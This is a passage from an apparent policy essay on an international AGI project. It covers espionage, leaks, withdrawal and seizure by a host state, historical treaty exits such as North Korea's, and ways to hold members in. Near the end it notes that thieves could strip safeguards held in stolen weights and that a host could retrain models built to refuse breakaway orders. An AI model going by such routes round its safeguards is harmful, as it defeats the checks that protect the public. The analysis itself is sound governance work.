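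The plan requires each enclave to sit inside a single facility and large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this could make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. That is a problem for a joint project, because spreading the machines across several countries is one of the main safeguards against seizure. A project may therefore have to choose between one well-guarded site, which its host can seize, and several sites, which are harder to guard against spies.

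The other difficulty is vetting. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can screen staff well enough without government help. A company can turn to its own government, but in a joint project the host's government is one of the likely spies. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies are already recruiting from US intelligence agencies. Such recruits would do little to reassure partners in a US-hosted project. If each state vetted its own citizens, the others would have to trust its judgement, as the Americans trusted Britain's about Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

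Requiring two people from different member states for every sensitive operation would partly reduce the risk, because a spy would need a foreign accomplice. Partners could also station inspectors at the data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that physical inspections can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet. But inspectors would also have access and could be spies themselves. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that all sides trust "a tall order".

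### Could leaks make the project more stable?

Some of this security may be unnecessary. Goldstein and Salib argue that for two rivals "leaks are a feature", because the danger is that one of them gets ahead. When researchers from both countries share an office, ideas spread and neither side can build a secret lead. Both governments also receive the finished model, so neither has much reason to steal it.

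Defenders of an Intelsat for AGI can similarly argue that some spread of its technology is welcome because it keeps power from concentrating in one state, and that states with a place in the project have less reason to build rival systems. Critics think that a multilateral project might be unable to keep its technology from spreading, and that this alone could be enough reason to reject the idea. To limit the spread, the project could admit few members, require strong security from contractors and governments, and share less than Intelsat did, for instance by giving each founder only a piece of the encrypted weights. These measures mainly work against outsiders, because a government that helps to secure the project will also know where its defences are weakest.

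The case for leaks depends on how much compute each member has. Goldstein and Salib accept this, so they propose splitting the chips as well as the model. Without such a split, estimates by Abecassis and colleagues suggest that the US could run five copies of the model for every one that China ran. The gap between the US and the smaller of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan would be far wider, so sharing the model alone would not protect those members from domination.

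Leaks also reassure only if they are visible. If a rival secretly copies the newest model, the project's members still believe they are ahead and may act on that belief. If the rival obtains only an older model, it may fear the project has something better. Open sharing avoids both problems, so Goldstein and Salib's argument supports giving members a right to access the models much more than tolerating spies.

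The argument fails when the thief is outside the project. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could wipe out years of technological advantage and intensify a race. Losing that advantage matters for safety because, as Bostrom explains, a leading developer can pause to test its safeguards only if no competitor is close behind. A thief could also remove the safeguards, many of which are in the weights, and pass on an unrestricted copy, much as Khan passed on Urenco's designs.

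Sharing with more members makes this kind of theft more likely, because outsiders need only break into the member with the weakest security. Suppose each member holds a copy of the model and outsiders have a 5% chance each year of stealing each copy, with the risks independent. The chance that they steal at least one copy is then about 10% a year with two members and 37% with nine.

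## Withdrawal by the host or by a partner

A host that withdraws keeps the chips, the power supply and probably a copy of the model, though foreign staff may go home. Its government can give notice under the treaty, wait for the notice to expire and then take over data centres that no agreement protects any longer. Withdrawal can therefore give a host the same result as seizure without breaking the law, and its partners would find it harder to justify retaliation. In the toy model of seizure, halving the retaliation penalty from 20 to 10 lowers the US threshold from 0.72 to 0.62.

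A partner that hosts no part of the project can withdraw only its future payments, its staff and what they know. The harm would come mostly from a rival programme, which the partner could start alone or with other leavers because the ban on large training runs outside the project may no longer bind it. Forethought suggests that US allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", after the European planemaker that competes with Boeing, unless the US agreed to a joint project. Allies that later left the project could carry out the same threat. They would have few chips but would know the project's methods.

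In MacAskill's plan, other founders host half the machines, so some partners that withdrew would also be withdrawing as hosts. A departing founder might also take its piece of the encrypted weights, and if four left at once with their pieces, the rest could not unlock the model.

MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that international law still lets a member leave such a treaty if all the others consent, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A member can also plead an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. The arrival of AGI would hardly count, since the treaty exists to build it. But leaving out the clause may not keep members in, because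 a state with no lawful way out is more likely to break the agreement.

### How expected exits unravel a project

Suppose that the host would gain by seizing the project from month 30 onwards, and that a partner needs 12 months to build its own data centre. To be ready in time, the partner has to leave by month 18, when the host still has no reason to seize anything. If the host would already gain by seizing the project in month 12, the partner should not join at all.

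The 12-month figure is realistic. Finke reports that the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre is a year, and that the fastest-built frontier facility took about four months. A partner that thinks seizure unlikely may still stay, because it would lose a year or more of benefits by leaving early.

One departure can also cause the next. If nine members split a cost of 90 equally, each pays 10. A member that values the project at 9 leaves, and the other eight now pay 11.25 each. A member that values it at 11 then leaves too, which raises each share to about 12.9, and so on. In MacAskill's plan the US would pay most of the cost, so losing a small partner would affect the others' budgets less, but the project would probably end if the US left.

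Any member of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battle fleets, could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons and relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for inspections. The agency is not a party to the treaty, and a state can leave one without leaving the other. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and the treaty in 2003.

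North Korea left the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with a single diplomatic note, dated 13 June 1994 and effective the same day, according to the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*. The agency maintained that North Korea still had to accept inspections because it remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty has stricter exit terms. Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) write that the drafters started from the exit clause of an earlier test-ban treaty and added requirements, apparently to make withdrawal harder. A withdrawing member still judges for itself whether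 its reasons are good enough.

North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with almost no warning. It first gave notice on 12 March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded a special inspection, but suspended that notice in June with one day left. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, it began cutting seals and disabling cameras at its nuclear sites in December 2002, then ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it revived the old notice and declared an "automatic and immediate" withdrawal, according to Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, and the withdrawal took effect the next day.

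That April, the Security Council expressed concern, but it imposed sanctions only after North Korea reported a nuclear test in October 2006. The treaty's members have never issued an agreed statement on whether the withdrawal was valid.

When North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it was in a similar position to the host of an AGI project, because its reactor, fuel and staff were already on its own territory. Its withdrawal also shows that cutting off benefits can backfire. An international consortium suspended deliveries of heavy fuel oil after the US reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. North Korea then cited the suspension as its reason for lifting the freeze on its nuclear plants.

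Iranian politicians have recently debated when to leave the same treaty. In September 2026, one member of parliament proposed withdrawal. Another, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, argued that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because even discussing withdrawal could harm the country, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto's *Iranian parliamentary proposal to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). The Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that a senior lawmaker said in November that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided to leave.

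Ardestani advises the opposite of what the partner in the example above should do. A state that can build in secret does best to leave late, once it has what it wants, but one that cannot hide a data centre has to leave early.

### CERN and Intelsat

CERN's members can leave by giving notice, and few have done so. Yugoslavia left in 1961. Spain left in 1969, largely over the cost, and returned in 1983. Russia was never a member, but it was an observer from 1991 to 2022 and supplied equipment and several hundred researchers. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's member states decided to let the cooperation agreements with Russia lapse, and the agreements ended on 30 November 2024.

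CERN's record is weak evidence about a project with military value, because CERN keeps little secret. Spain could read its published results for free while it was not a member. A state that leaves loses access to the accelerators and gains nothing to use against the others. CERN does show that states will share expensive machines for decades when none of them would gain much by leaving. The break with Russia shows that even this kind of project can lose a participant over a war unrelated to its work.

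Intelsat had more strategic value, and its members could compete with it without leaving. The US began with 60.1% of the votes under interim agreements signed in 1964, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. The resulting agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US at 40% of the votes, took management away from an American company and created a procedure for approving separate systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden.

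Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s and from regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001. Its near-monopoly on international satellite communications had lasted more than a decade, which could be long enough for an AGI project. But armed forces built their own satellites from the start, so Intelsat never controlled the most dangerous use of its technology.

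| Institution | Exit terms | What members did | What a leaver keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Written notice | North Korea left in a day (1994) | Its own nuclear plants |
| NPT | Three months' notice, with reasons | North Korea left (2003) | Its own nuclear plants, now without inspectors |
| CERN | Written notice | Yugoslavia and Spain left; Spain returned | Trained physicists and published results |
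| Intelsat | Written notice | Members stayed and built competing systems | Ground stations and technical knowledge |

### What might hold members in

MacAskill's plan ties many benefits to good behaviour rather than to membership. A country outside the project can still use the models, trade in AI products and receive some of the profits, as long as it does no large training runs without permission. A partner that leaves loses its votes and its right to buy the most advanced chips. If it then starts a rival programme, it also loses all AI-related trade, so the most harmful kind of exit carries the heaviest penalty.

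The penalty would do little to restrain the US. Enforcing the agreement and deciding whether an outsider is in good standing both require two-thirds of the votes, and the other members would have at most 48%. If the US left with a decisive strategic advantage, it would hardly need anyone else's AI products.

Controlling the chip supply would work well against a state that leaves with few chips. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC's members block exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines to outsiders and to members that break the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip by a unique digital identity. The registry could reveal that a member was hoarding chips before it gave notice. But neither measure would stop a host from using the chips it already has.

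Long notice periods give the remaining members time to respond. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing member would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The other members could still act against that member afterwards if it did dangerous AI work. Finke recommends only four months, because members may need to leave quickly if an outsider starts to catch up.

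A notice period can also make a project break up sooner. If the partner in the earlier example may not start building until its notice expires, a 12-month period means it has to give notice in month 6 instead of month 18. And a state that already dominates the others can ignore the requirement to disarm.

Members could also raise their contributions step by step, each matching the others' increases. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) propose this "tit for tat" approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Any country that became worried about safety or security could hold back its next payment. Larger contributions would also leave less money for a secret programme. A state that can afford to spend $100 billion on AI could hide a programme of up to $90 billion if it gave the project $10 billion, but only up to $40 billion if it gave $60 billion.

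This limits what each member can lose in the early rounds. It works less well near the end, because tit for tat depends on the members expecting another round. Once the project is close to AGI, the host may no longer need its partners' next payment, and the data centres they have already paid for are on its soil.

MacAskill's draft treaty is interim, and a permanent agreement would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Interim terms helped Intelsat start quickly because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would give the allies a better deal later. AGI could instead widen the American lead, and after several years the US might be so far ahead that its partners had nothing left to bargain with. Forethought accepts that the US would be less willing to promise future concessions if it expected its dominance to grow. The partners would be safer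 settling the permanent terms before AGI exists.

None of these measures reliably restrains a state that already has a decisive strategic advantage, and Forethought leaves open whether anything could. The project could also build restraint into the AI. MacAskill's draft would forbid it to make its models loyal to any single country or person, so they might refuse to help a host that had broken away. But a host with the weights could retrain the models, so this would probably delay the host at most, as a kill switch would.

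### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some critics would replace the joint laboratory with inspections of national projects. One group argues, without relying on the danger of defection, that AI safety suffers more from a lack of enforcement and political will than from a lack of research. They expect any joint laboratory that governments are likely to build to trail the leading companies, which they think are very unlikely to merge. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to set up an inspectorate to enforce them.

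These critics can also point to the danger of defection. Because each state keeps its own machines and models, a host has no shared ones to seize.

Secret work remains a problem. In North Korea, the agency's inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in 1992, soon after they began work, but could not make the government open two suspected waste sites. The superintelligence agreement would give inspectors access to a suspected AI site within 24 hours. However, its executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so a state on the council could presumably block an inspection of itself. According to the draft, intelligence services should notice large secret projects, but a few researchers with ordinary hardware would be much harder to find. The agreement would offer asylum to whistleblowers partly for this reason.

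Withdrawal may be an even bigger problem for an inspectorate than for a joint laboratory. Any member that leaves an inspectorate keeps all its chips, models and staff, as a host leaving a joint laboratory would, and it can begin a forbidden training run the same day unless it has agreed to give up its chips. A partner that left a joint laboratory with no machines of its own would first have to build a data centre.
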